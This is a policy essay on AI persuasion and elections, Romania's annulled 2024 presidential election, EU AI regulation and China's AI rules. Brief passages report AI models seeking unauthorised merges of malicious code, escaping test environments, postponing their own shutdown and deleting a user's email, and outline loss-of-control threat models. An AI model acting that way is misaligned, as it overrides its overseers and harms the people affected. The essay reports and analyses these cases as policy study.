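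Simon accepts the findings of the newer persuasion experiments, but argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that being persuasive is the easy part and attention is scarce, since a campaign has to find people willing to listen before it can persuade them.

The November 2026 midterms gave sceptics better evidence. Tadepalli reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements and admitted that these had not been very effective. One campaign used chatbots to canvass by text message, and 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, well below the 4.7% needed in the Georgia example. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, reports that as of late October Harvard's Ash Center had found "no standout stories of deepfakes significantly misleading a particular segment of voters". Foreign operations look no more effective.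 OpenAI's first report on covert campaigns that used its models covered five campaigns. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread, and several had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was answering.

Tadepalli also argues, less convincingly, that polling errors show AI advertisements didn't persuade voters. Republicans did about 90% of the spending on these advertisements, so effective ones should have given Republican candidates better results than pollsters predicted. In fact it was Democrats who did better than predicted, by roughly four points in the most important contests. But polls go wrong for many reasons, and a poll taken after the advertisements ran would already include anyone they had persuaded. Advertisements also differ from conversations, so their failure is poor evidence about whether talking with AI changes opinions.

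The sceptics' best argument is about attention, but it applies to strangers who want to start a conversation, not to the assistant that a voter already consults or the company that trains it. A propaganda site that fails to attract human readers can still do harm if chatbots use it as a source. The evidence so far suggests that mass persuasion by campaigns and foreign governments has modest effects, but it gives much less confidence that the same is true of the handful of companies whose assistants hundreds of millions of people use.

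Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, agrees that AI's social influence is within the human range today but thinks it may soon go well beyond it. He regards it as a key ability in many of the earliest routes to an AI takeover. Existing data give limited support for a rapid rise. Hackenburg and Tappin's team estimated in 2025 that a hundred times more computing power in training would add only about 3 points. But changes in the later stages of training produced a similar gain between two versions of GPT-4o, so computing power alone is a poor predictor.

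An AI system also doesn't need to persuade an electorate to get help from people. In the summer of 2026, during a test of hacking ability, a model tried without authorisation to persuade the volunteer in charge of an open-source software project to accept malicious code, according to the AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). The model needed to convince only one person, and could have tried many others if the volunteer refused.

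## Romania's annulled election and the European Union's rules

On December 6, 2024, two days before the final round, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the country's entire presidential election. Its ruling, *Hotărârea nr.32 din 6 decembrie 2024* (2024), cites the hidden use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence" as one reason, and the case has since become a standard European example of what AI can do to democracy. The intelligence files behind the ruling describe a large online campaign with concealed backers but contain almost nothing about AI.

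### From less than 1% to first place

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had praised Vladimir Putin, was polling below 1% at the start of November 2024. He was polling at 10.6% a few days before the first round on November 24 and won it with 22.94%, according to the Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024). Elena Lasconi, a centre-right mayor, came second. The prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, missed the runoff by about 2,700 votes.

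The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on December 2. Two days later the president's office published notes that the security agencies had presented to the country's defence council the week before. The judges then took up the case on their own initiative and unanimously annulled the election, although Romanians abroad had already started voting in the second round.

In its first note, the Romanian Intelligence Service, the country's domestic agency, described a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. Some were years old but had hardly posted before November 11. The organisers used the messaging app Telegram to tell followers which hashtags and emojis to use and how to alter a copied video so that TikTok would treat it as original. TikTok's recommendation algorithm, which chooses what each user sees next, then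 showed the videos to more people. The VIGINUM (2025) report, from the French government agency that tracks foreign interference online, called this "astroturfing", or faking a grassroots movement.

Georgescu also escaped rules that applied to his rivals. TikTok had not marked him as a candidate, so it treated his videos as entertainment while it filtered other candidates' posts. On November 20 the electoral bureau ordered the removal of his unlabelled campaign material. TikTok said two days later that it had complied, but the intelligence service found that Romanians could still see the posts on election day.

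The agencies disagreed about how much the network mattered. In its *Information Note*, the Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs reported finding no artificial amplification on TikTok up to election day. It dated the surge to hundreds of millions of views from November 25, when Georgescu had already won the first round and people across the country were looking him up. If the ministry was right, much of his online fame resulted from his success. TikTok's later disclosures support the intelligence service. InfoRadar (2025), a Romanian defence ministry site, reports that the company removed six covert networks aimed at Romanians between September and December. The networks backed several candidates, Georgescu most of all. TikTok removed the largest, which had more than 27,000 accounts, only after the first round.

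Nobody has shown how many votes any of this won. Georgescu's vote share was more than double his share in polls taken a few days earlier, but polls often miss late shifts towards an outsider, and Romanians had many other reasons to vote against the governing parties.

### Who paid

Georgescu told the electoral authority that his campaign had cost nothing. The Romanian Intelligence Service traced part of the money to Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian programmer with ties to cryptocurrency firms. TikTok confirmed that his account, "bogpr", had paid $381,000 in the month before the vote to users who promoted Georgescu. The intelligence service also reported that a South African company had offered Romanian influencers €1,000 to distribute a video. On October 9, 2026, prosecutors sent Peșchir to trial on charges of corrupting voters through 874 separate acts (Digi24, *Bogdan Peşchir, finanţatorul campaniei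 lui Călin Georgescu pe TikTok*, 2026). He has not been convicted.

A second stream of money went to influencers. The Interior Ministry found that more than 100 of them, with about eight million active followers between them, had posted videos about the qualities of an ideal president under a hashtag meaning "balance and verticality". An online marketplace paid them roughly 400 lei, about €80, for every 20,000 followers. Most did not know they were helping a particular candidate, because Georgescu's name appeared only in the comments, where other accounts had posted it many times. The ministry called the operation "identical" to one that Russia had run in Ukraine before the invasion.

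Two weeks after the annulment, the investigative site Snoop reported that Romania's tax authority had traced the influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, a pro-European member of the governing coalition that had its own presidential candidate. The campaign drew 2.4 million views, and a source at the tax authority told Snoop it was a shock that the party's public funding had promoted another candidate (Euronews (2024)). The party's agency, Kensington Communication, denied having worked for Georgescu. Spotmedia's *The company that carried out PNL's TikTok campaigns denies promoting Călin Georgescu* reports the agency's claim that its hashtag had been "balance and sincerity" and that someone had changed it on the marketplace without the agency's involvement. The agency said it would file a criminal complaint. Perhaps Georgescu's supporters hijacked a clumsy advertisement. Either way,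 the campaign's resemblance to a Russian operation was not a reliable sign of who had paid for it.

The evidence of Russian involvement is stronger for the cyberattacks than for the TikTok campaign. The Romanian Intelligence Service counted more than 85,000 attacks on election computer systems from over 33 countries (*Note No. 2 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense*, 2024). It thought the scale pointed to a state but had no clear data on the attacker or on any effect on the vote. In May 2025 the French site Mediapart reported, citing French officials, that Romania had since traced the attacks to Russia's foreign intelligence service (Ernst, in *Romania reportedly holds hard evidence of Russian interference in 2024 presidential elections*). On the TikTok campaign, Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence* (2025), an opinion piece hostile to the annulment, argues that the published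 files contain no concrete proof of a Russian link to Georgescu. Investigative journalists at VSquare, who take the interference seriously, also found that nobody had yet proved it.

A criminal trial of Georgescu is unlikely to establish who ran the accounts before the vote, even if he is convicted. In August 2026 the High Court allowed proceedings against him, the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 others for actions against the constitutional order (Dumitrescu (2026), in *Romania’s High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu*), but prosecutors accuse them of planning violent unrest after the annulment.

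### How much of it was AI

The judges attributed the complaint about AI to the intelligence notes, but the files that describe the campaign, the Romanian Intelligence Service's two notes and the Interior Ministry's, do not mention AI. The Foreign Intelligence Service's *Analysis of national security risks* (2024) describes how Russia uses AI to produce content quickly, defame candidates with deepfakes and tailor propaganda to individuals, but it does not connect any of these methods with Georgescu.

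Nor did the judges identify a single AI-made video, voice or comment. They wrote that candidates, parties and supporters must be open about their use of AI, since otherwise voters cannot form an opinion properly, and that fairness between candidates depends partly on how they use it. These are general principles. Their findings about the actual campaign concern abuse of platform algorithms, unlabelled advertising, preferential treatment by social media and undeclared money. The references to AI may owe something to a declaration on digital technologies and AI in elections, which the Venice Commission adopted on the day of the ruling and which the judges cited repeatedly. (The Venice Commission is a body of constitutional lawyers that advises the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU.)

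AI did play a part in a broader sense, because TikTok's recommendation algorithm is a machine-learning system and the organisers succeeded by learning what it promotes. But TikTok built the algorithm to keep people watching, years before anyone could generate a convincing video from a text prompt, and it ranks dance clips the same way. If using it made the Romanian case an "AI election", almost every recent campaign would be one too.

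Even automation seems to have had a limited role. The intelligence service reported that the campaign used no bot farms on TikTok, and that the company regarded the people behind the accounts as "coordinated volunteers". Generative AI could still have written some of the comments, since the Interior Ministry noticed oddities in their wording and short AI-written texts are hard to recognise. After a briefing that December, Mihai Weber, a senior member of parliament, alleged that Russia had used AI to influence the public agenda, but he gave no details (Romania Insider's *Russia launched cyberattacks against Romania trying to influence electoral process*). On the published evidence, people with money, patience and a good understanding of TikTok could have run the same campaign in 2019.

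AI-made content is much better documented outside Romania. Before Moldova's parliamentary election of September 2025, fact-checkers uncovered about 100 TikTok accounts and 2,000 videos in a campaign that used AI to spread Russian disinformation (EDMO's *TikTok AI bots are amplifying Russian disinformation ahead of Moldova's elections*). They cite the Russian exile publication The Insider, which attributed AI-made material about the election to Matryoshka, a network of automated accounts that it says the Kremlin coordinates. Often, one account in the network uploads a clip and dozens of others repost it so that it appears to be going viral. The Moldovan government's centre against disinformation, StratCom (2025), listed AI as one of many tools, along with forged documents, rigged opinion polls and paid advertisements. The governing pro-European party kept its majority.

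During the Dutch election campaign of October 2025, journalists revealed that two members of parliament from Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom were running a Facebook page with AI-made images of Frans Timmermans, the leader of the main left-wing list. Some of the images showed police arresting him. Wilders apologised to Timmermans. Images like these can humiliate an opponent whether or not viewers think they are real, and domestic politicians can spread them without a foreign state's help.

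### Whether the annulment did more damage than the campaign

*The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024), a legal commentary published on Verfassungsblog the day after the ruling, calls the decision "extreme and deeply concerning". Four days before the ruling, the same judges had let the first round stand. Millions of people had cast valid ballots, nobody had shown that the count was wrong, and the ruling stopped the leading candidate. To a voter who already suspects that the system is rigged, this looks like proof. In February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance used the case at a security conference in Munich to argue that European governments feared their own voters.

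Later events partly support the objection. In March 2025 the electoral bureau barred Georgescu from running again, and the Constitutional Court upheld the ban. George Simion, the leader of the nationalist party AUR, took up his cause and won 41% in the first round of the rerun on May 4, far more than Georgescu had received. Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, beat Simion in the runoff on May 18 with about 54%, and the court refused Simion's request to annul the result. Disinformation also continued after the runoff, when a doctored Euronews story about supposed interference in the vote circulated. The Foreign Ministry saw Russian methods behind the wider campaign that included the story (Romania Insider's *Romania points to "Russian hallmarks" on still ongoing disinformation attack*).

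The dispute continues. In September 2026, Dan's office was still preparing a report on the annulment and Russian influence (Digi24, *Nicușor Dan a explicat „miza” raportului despre anularea alegerilor din 2024*, 2026). AUR presented its own report in November, and the presidency replied that AUR's report brought "no new arguments to the legal debate" (Rachieru, *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report*, 2026).

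Defenders of annulment reply that leaving a manipulated result in place also damages stability, perhaps for longer. The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025), which does not examine the Romanian facts, accepts that voters must normally be able to trust that their vote is final. But it argues that a country needs some power to annul, because campaign rules lose their effect if no court can enforce them. The Commission also rejects the demand for proof that irregularities changed the result, since nobody can count the votes won by a hidden campaign. In its view, it is enough that the irregularities raise "genuine and objective doubts". The threshold should still be high, and a court that acts on its own initiative has to explain its evidence and why it believes the outcome may have been affected.

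Whether the campaign could have changed "the outcome" depends on what that term means. Ciolacu finished only about 2,700 votes behind Lasconi, so even a weak campaign for Georgescu could have changed who faced him in the runoff. Georgescu himself finished about 350,000 votes ahead of Ciolacu, so the campaign would have had to move votes on that scale to secure his own place. The judges wrote that the manipulation had distorted the will of the voters and that the exposure of one candidate reduced that of the others, but they did not estimate either effect or argue that the campaign had changed who reached the runoff.

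The judges also opened the case file and decided the case on the same day, which left the candidates little chance to contest the evidence. According to Radio Romania International's *The Venice Commission and the Romanian elections* (2025), the commission advised that an annulment should not rest solely on classified information, and that courts should clearly state the violations and evidence. Romania's notes were public by the time of the ruling, but they were summaries that did not include the underlying data.

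The reply therefore makes a better case for having a power to annul than for using it here. The finding about money was the most solid, because Georgescu's declared budget of zero is hard to reconcile with six-figure payments to people promoting him, although the files do not show that he arranged them. The ruling would have been easier to defend if the court had based it on that finding, with evidence that the candidates could dispute. It would have been better still if TikTok had removed or labelled the posts on November 21, while voters still had time to judge them. European law mostly aims at this earlier stage.

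### Which European law covers which danger

The European Union addresses harms to the information environment mainly by regulating the companies that distribute content, and loss of control by regulating the companies that build the most capable models. These rules are spread across several laws.

| Law | Who must act | Main duty | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate | 6% of worldwide turnover | 2023 for the first platforms |
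| Political advertising regulation | Sponsors, advertising firms, platforms | Label political advertisements and name who paid | 6% of turnover or budget | October 2025 |
| AI Act, labelling | Makers and professional users of generative AI | Mark AI-made content and disclose deepfakes | 3% of turnover or €15 million | August 2026 |
| AI Act, most capable models | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
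| AI Act, "high-risk" systems | Makers and users of systems intended to influence votes | Risk management, documentation, human oversight | 3% of turnover or €15 million | December 2027 |

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to study how their design, including the recommendation algorithm, could harm elections, to reduce those risks and to submit to outside audits. It does not make publishing a falsehood illegal. Its focus on platform design fits the Romanian case quite well. On December 17, 2024, eleven days after the annulment, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok over its handling of election risks. The Commission said it would examine the recommendation algorithm, particularly its exposure to coordinated manipulation, and the company's policies on political advertisements and paid political content. Opening proceedings does not establish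 a breach, and such cases can take years.

The advertising regulation fits the Romanian case even better because it deals with hidden payment. It covers paid influencers and bans sponsors from outside the EU in the last three months before a vote. The Romanian judges cited it, but its main rules did not yet apply.

The AI Act's labelling rules would have made almost no difference in Romania, where no important deepfake has been found. They are meant for cases like the Dutch one. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose it, with lighter duties for obvious satire and art, and the makers of the tools must embed a mark that software can detect. The law exempts private individuals acting for personal purposes. It also does little to stop people who intend to deceive, such as whoever imitated the Irish broadcaster's bulletin in 2025, although an embedded mark may help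 a platform detect the fake if nobody has removed it.

Neither law fits chatbots well. The Digital Services Act applies to a chatbot only to the extent that it works as a platform or search engine. The AI Act's high-risk category covers systems "intended" to influence voting, which is not the stated purpose of an everyday assistant.

### How both concerns entered the code of practice

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models address both concerns. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk. Legislators left the details to a code of practice. Companies may choose whether to sign, but the duties apply either way, and signing is the simplest way to show that they comply.

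The final code, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025, names four risks that every signatory must analyse for such models:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The code gives loss of control and harmful manipulation the same formal status. It lists misalignment, deception and resistance to changes in a model's goals as possible causes of loss of control. It defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make important decisions, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

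This list draws on the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. The act's preamble mentions both disinformation that threatens democratic values and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Independent experts then drafted the code, with comments from about a thousand companies, academics and campaigners. One of the chairs was Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who has warned for years about losing control of it.

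The first draft appeared on November 14, 2024, ten days before Romania's first round, so the election cannot explain why manipulation was on the list. That draft named six risks: the four above, the use of models to automate AI research, and large-scale discrimination. Its entry on persuasion mentioned election interference and loss of trust in the media. By the third draft, in March 2025, the compulsory list was down to four. Automated AI research had become one of the ways control might be lost, and discrimination had moved to a list of further risks that companies might consider.

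This provoked a dispute much like the one between the "near-term" and "long-term" camps. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that the draft made attention to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, left the process because it saw no concrete protection for access to reliable news. The final text partly addresses these objections. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, but they have more freedom to decide which of these matter.

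The final code kept harmful manipulation as one of its four risks, but in a form that suits the concern about powerful models better than the concern about easily made fakes. The drafters looked for dangers that arise from the capabilities of the largest models, so the code does not cover a voice clone from a small program or the slow growth of doubt about real recordings. A small model trained to persuade can also fall below the computing threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are among the companies that signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the four risks, and Meta refused to sign.

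### The first enforcement under the AI Act

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale in the EU and fine the developer. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their test environments that summer, so the office already had a first case to take up.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed in Dublin that October that the office had sent both companies requests for information. The office had found the documents they published voluntarily insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used, and that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control". The Commission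 also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any EU-based organisations.

On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a spokesperson would confirm only that officials were "currently assessing the replies". The report of planned investigations therefore relies on unnamed sources, and neither company has been found to have broken the law.

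The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The break-ins happened during tests, so a case would depend on whether this exemption covers them, which lawyers dispute (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give this view some support, because they treat a model as regulated from the start of its main training run, well before release. However, the guidelines do not bind the EU's courts.

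If the exemption covers all internal testing, the law on loss of control would apply to any company only once its model reaches customers, although the incidents so far suggest that the danger can arise earlier, inside the laboratory. But if the Commission's powers are read broadly, companies that fear a fine may test dangerous capabilities less, or disclose less of what they find.

### Whether Europe's priorities are moving

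In 2026 the EU eased some AI rules and tightened another. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for systems intended to influence votes now start in December 2027, eight months after France elects its next president.

The same amendment bans AI-generated child sexual abuse material and "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026. Pressure for it grew after users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced such images of women and children in large numbers the previous winter. Like the Take It Down Act in the United States, the ban covers fakes that have identifiable victims.

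Timing explains this and the planned investigations more simply than a shift in Europe's focus from elections to loss of control would. The AI Office received its powers a few weeks after two companies had admitted in writing to exactly the kind of incident that the code describes, so it had reason to send a letter even if its priorities had not changed. EU law is also still stronger on election risks. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its turnover for neglecting them, twice the maximum for a developer that neglects loss of control. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly for misleading users about which accounts were verified.

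But enforcement may focus on the harms that are easier to prove. An agent that breaks into another company's computers leaves logs and a victim who complains. If an assistant quietly favoured one candidate, each user would see only their own conversation, and perhaps only the developer could detect the pattern. The AI Office could ask for that evidence, since the code also requires signatories to analyse harmful manipulation. Virkkunen did not include harmful manipulation among the subjects she listed in Dublin.

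## China: from controlling content to planning for loss of control

China wrote binding rules on AI-made content earlier than almost any other country, and most of them extend an older system of content control. Developers must show regulators that a chatbot keeps to the Communist Party's positions before they can offer it to the public, whereas in the European Union a developer could face an investigation if its chatbot quietly steered users' political views. Loss of control over AI appeared in Chinese official documents later, most of them non-binding, but in 2026 it also appeared in the president's speeches and the party's leading theory journal.

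### Four sets of binding rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices the Chinese internet, is the agency behind all four sets of rules. Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, interviewed Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Sheehan says that Chinese officials started from whatever problem worried them, while the EU tried to cover most AI systems with one law. The officials thought that recommendation algorithms threatened their power to set the news agenda and that deepfakes and generative AI threatened social stability, so they wrote separate rules for each technology.

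A feed that ranks stories by clicks has no editor for the party to telephone, as it can at a state newspaper. In April 2018 regulators closed a popular joke-sharing app owned by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologised for a product that had strayed from socialist values and promised to increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. Since March 2022, the rules on recommendation algorithms have required companies across the industry to promote "mainstream values" and have staff intervene in front pages and trending lists. Companies may not fake accounts or likes to influence opinion, and they must let users switch off personalised recommendations. A service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must also register its algorithm with the CAC. Fines are trivial by European standards, at most 100,000 yuan (roughly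 €12,000), but officials can also order a service to stop publishing, which matters far more to a company.

The CAC issued its rules on "deep synthesis", its term for deepfakes and similar media, in November 2022, five days before ChatGPT appeared. They took effect the following January. A company that offers such tools must tell users to get a person's consent before altering their face or voice. It must also verify users' identities, keep logs and put a visible label on anything likely to mislead the public. Nobody may use the tools to make fake news, or content that endangers national security or harms the country's image.

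ChatGPT immediately made parts of these rules outdated, and within months the CAC had drafted new ones for generative AI. The draft of April 2023 required everything a model produced to be true and accurate, which no developer of language models could guarantee. Other parts of the bureaucracy objected, and Sheehan paraphrases their complaint as a refusal to "sacrifice our AI industry entirely at the altar of censoring" what language models produce. The final version, in force since August 2023, requires providers only to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and exempts research and any service that the public in mainland China cannot use. It kept the political requirements that providers uphold "core socialist values" and that their models not produce content that incites people to subvert state power, overthrow the socialist system or undermine national unity. Providers are responsible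 for the output as its producers.

The labelling rules of September 2025 add detail to the earlier duty to mark synthetic media. AI-made text, images, audio and video must carry a noticeable label, and the file must contain hidden data identifying the company that produced it. Platforms must check what users upload. If they find the hidden data, they tell viewers that the material is AI-made. If they don't, they mark the post as possibly AI-made when the uploader declares the use of AI, and as suspected AI-made when they only detect traces of AI. The EU's labelling duties began eleven months later and exempt private individuals, whereas China's require anyone who posts AI-made material to declare it.

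### How regulators test for forbidden answers

A chatbot that could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment before launch. TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, set out the tests in February 2024, and a similar national standard replaced them in November 2025. The committee listed 31 risks in five groups. The first group is political and contains eight kinds of content that violate core socialist values. The others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, personal rights such as privacy, and reliability in sensitive fields such as medicine.

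Developers begin with the training data. If more than 5% of the material sampled from a source is illegal or "unhealthy", they may not use that source. They also keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords. Then they test the model itself, using banks of questions that they have to keep up to date:

| What the test checks | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
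| Whether answers avoid all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses forbidden questions | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether the model answers permitted questions | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last test is needed because a model could do perfectly on forbidden questions by refusing every question about Chinese politics. The developer also has to show that the model will discuss China's political system, history and national heroes. Developers therefore have to teach their models which political answers are acceptable, rather than have them avoid politics altogether.

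Even a model that passes could answer 15 of 300 forbidden questions, which is far too many for a service with millions of users, so companies also filter conversations as they happen. In early 2025, users of DeepSeek's chatbot saw it start to answer sensitive questions and then replace its answers with a refusal. Chinese entrepreneurs told Sheehan in 2024 that the CAC was also still testing their models constantly and changing what counted as unacceptable from one day or week to the next, though he had expected it to relax once it had watered down the generative AI rules. These frequent changes let the CAC keep up with political news, which it could not do with a standard fixed in advance.

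The introduction to the 2024 standard also tells providers to watch for longer-term dangers, including models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons. Both concerns already appeared in the standard, but the committee set numerical pass marks for political content and none for self-copying.

### Protecting the public, protecting the party

In April 2023 a businessman in Fuzhou transferred 4.3 million yuan, about $600,000, after a video call with a fraudster who had used AI to imitate a friend's face and voice. Rules on consent and labelling are meant to prevent crimes like this and would make sense under any form of government. A chatbot's refusal to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 protects nobody from deception, because the killings happened. One way to tell whether a rule is meant to prevent deception is to ask whether it forbids true statements.

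| Rules | Protection from deception | Protection of the party |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms (2022) | No fake accounts or likes | Promotion of mainstream values, staff control of trending lists |
| Synthetic media (2023) | Consent for faces and voices, visible labels | No content that harms the country's image |
| Generative AI (2023) | Steps to improve accuracy | Core socialist values, political tests before launch |
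| Labelling (2025) | Visible labels on AI-made material | Hidden data that help officials trace a post |

Some provisions protect the public but can also be used to punish critics. In May 2023 police in Gansu province announced that they had detained a man who used ChatGPT to write versions of an invented story about a train crash with nine deaths, and posted them from many accounts to earn money from the traffic. The story could have frightened people, so the ban on fake news protected the public here. But the police suspected him of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", an offence that Chinese authorities also use against critics. The officials who enforce such rules also decide what is false, and they have been badly wrong. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for spreading false statements after he warned colleagues about a SARS-like illness, which turned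 out to be Covid-19.

Labels have a similar double use. Sheehan thinks their purpose is to stop deception that is criminal or harms the party's interests, and he expects the CAC to enforce them selectively. It might punish a platform that let an unlabelled political fake go viral, but ignore influencers who use AI copies of themselves to save time. A visible label also tells viewers that a video was made with AI. The hidden data, combined with the identity checks and logs required since 2023, could lead officials from an anonymous satirical clip to the person who made it.

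The political tests for chatbots are the clearest case of protecting the party, because they keep true information from people. That also damages the information environment. The tests are not evidence that the government fears AI-made falsehoods, although it seems to fear those too.

### How the meaning of "AI safety" changed

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which makes official statements easy to misread. In Sheehan's account, when the party used the word about AI before 2023, it mostly meant political stability and acceptable content. The Ministry of Science and Technology was the only part of the government to explicitly mention humans losing control of AI. The leadership treated the subject as a matter of managing public opinion and left it largely to the CAC.

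This changed within about 18 months of ChatGPT's release. Several of China's most prominent computer scientists publicly said they shared foreign colleagues' worries about catastrophe from misaligned systems. Perhaps the most influential was Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, whose university class trained many of the country's leading AI researchers and founders. In July 2024 a major meeting of the party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise "AI safety", and its decision placed this under public safety rather than content. Later official explanations grouped AI safety with large industrial accidents. Sheehan considers deepfakes a compliance matter for the CAC, outside this newer meaning of AI safety.

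Sheehan acknowledges that outsiders don't know what the top leaders understand about AI, and have to infer the scientists' influence from whom the leaders honour and consult. For example, Xi Jinping wrote Yao a personal letter of congratulation, which shows respect but doesn't show that Xi accepts Yao's view of the danger. The official documents are firmer evidence, and they became more specific over the next two years.

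### The two versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

Two organisations under the CAC, TC260 and the national computer emergency team, published the first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, note that leading laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, took part in the work on version 2.0. It covers nearly thirty risks and has no binding force. "Information content risks" kept their place, but most of what is new lies elsewhere:

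| Subject | Version of 2024 | Version 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power | Adds a sudden "leap" in intelligence before this happens, and a principle of preventing loss of control |
| Weapons | AI could lower the skill needed to make them | Extremists might retrieve weapons knowledge through AI; developers should exclude such data from training |
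| Downloadable models | No substantial discussion | Defects spread to systems built on them, and criminals can train "malicious models" |
| Work | A vague reference to changing attitudes to employment | A significant fall in demand for traditional labour |
| Grading of risks | None | By a system's intelligence, its use and the scale of its use |

The scenario about seeking power was already in the first version, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Version 2.0 described the danger as more abrupt. It also proposed that people keep the final decision at critical stages of an AI system, and that developers build in "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for "extreme situations". A circuit breaker in a stock exchange automatically halts trading when prices fall too far. In an AI system, it would presumably stop the program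 when some measurement crosses a limit, while one-click control would let a person stop it with a button.

The framework doesn't specify what the limit should be or who would check that the switch works. The idea also assumes that the AI system will leave its off switch alone, which is in doubt. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, postponed its own shutdown in the *ShutdownMod* trials. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 the same model got round the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. A switch outside the model's reach, such as one that cuts the power, would be a better safeguard than one in software that the model can edit.

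According to an explanatory article on the CAC's website, the new principle was meant to guard against loss of control that threatens human survival. In another, Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that version 2.0 had made existential risks a policy consideration. Officials do not have to follow these commentaries, but people writing for the regulator's website are unlikely to have come up with this interpretation on their own.

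Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster than the United States would with NIST's. Four months after publishing the first version, TC260 circulated a draft plan for the standards needed to implement it, and ten days after version 2.0 it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. But the finished standards Sheehan and Singer cite cover the labelling of AI-generated content, so this fast process produced standards for content before it produced any for loss of control.

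The CAC and other agencies then turned to AI agents. In May 2026 they issued guidelines that require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside poisoned data and manipulated algorithms, and give users the final say over an agent's decisions. Loss of control in this sense is closer to an everyday engineering problem than to a sudden leap in intelligence. It would include cases like the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email.

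### From Xi's speech to the Qiushi essay

Xi gave the opening address at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, after leaving earlier conferences to other officials. DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among specialists hosted at Stanford, treats this as a sign of the subject's importance to the government. Xi asked how people can get along with thinking machines and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions, according to Yicai's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026). He told the authorities to pay close attention to dangers that arise within AI and those that follow from its use, and said AI should "always remain under human control".

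As its title suggests, Xi's speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance* (2026), was also about fairness between countries. Safety and control made up one of its four points, alongside open innovation, mutual learning between civilisations and better global governance. Ng and Chan (2026) report in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* that Xi also objected to the "overstretching" of national security, by which he meant American limits on sharing technology. This complaint is weak evidence about whether his worry over control is sincere, because a leader can want AI under human control and still use the subject to criticise a rival.

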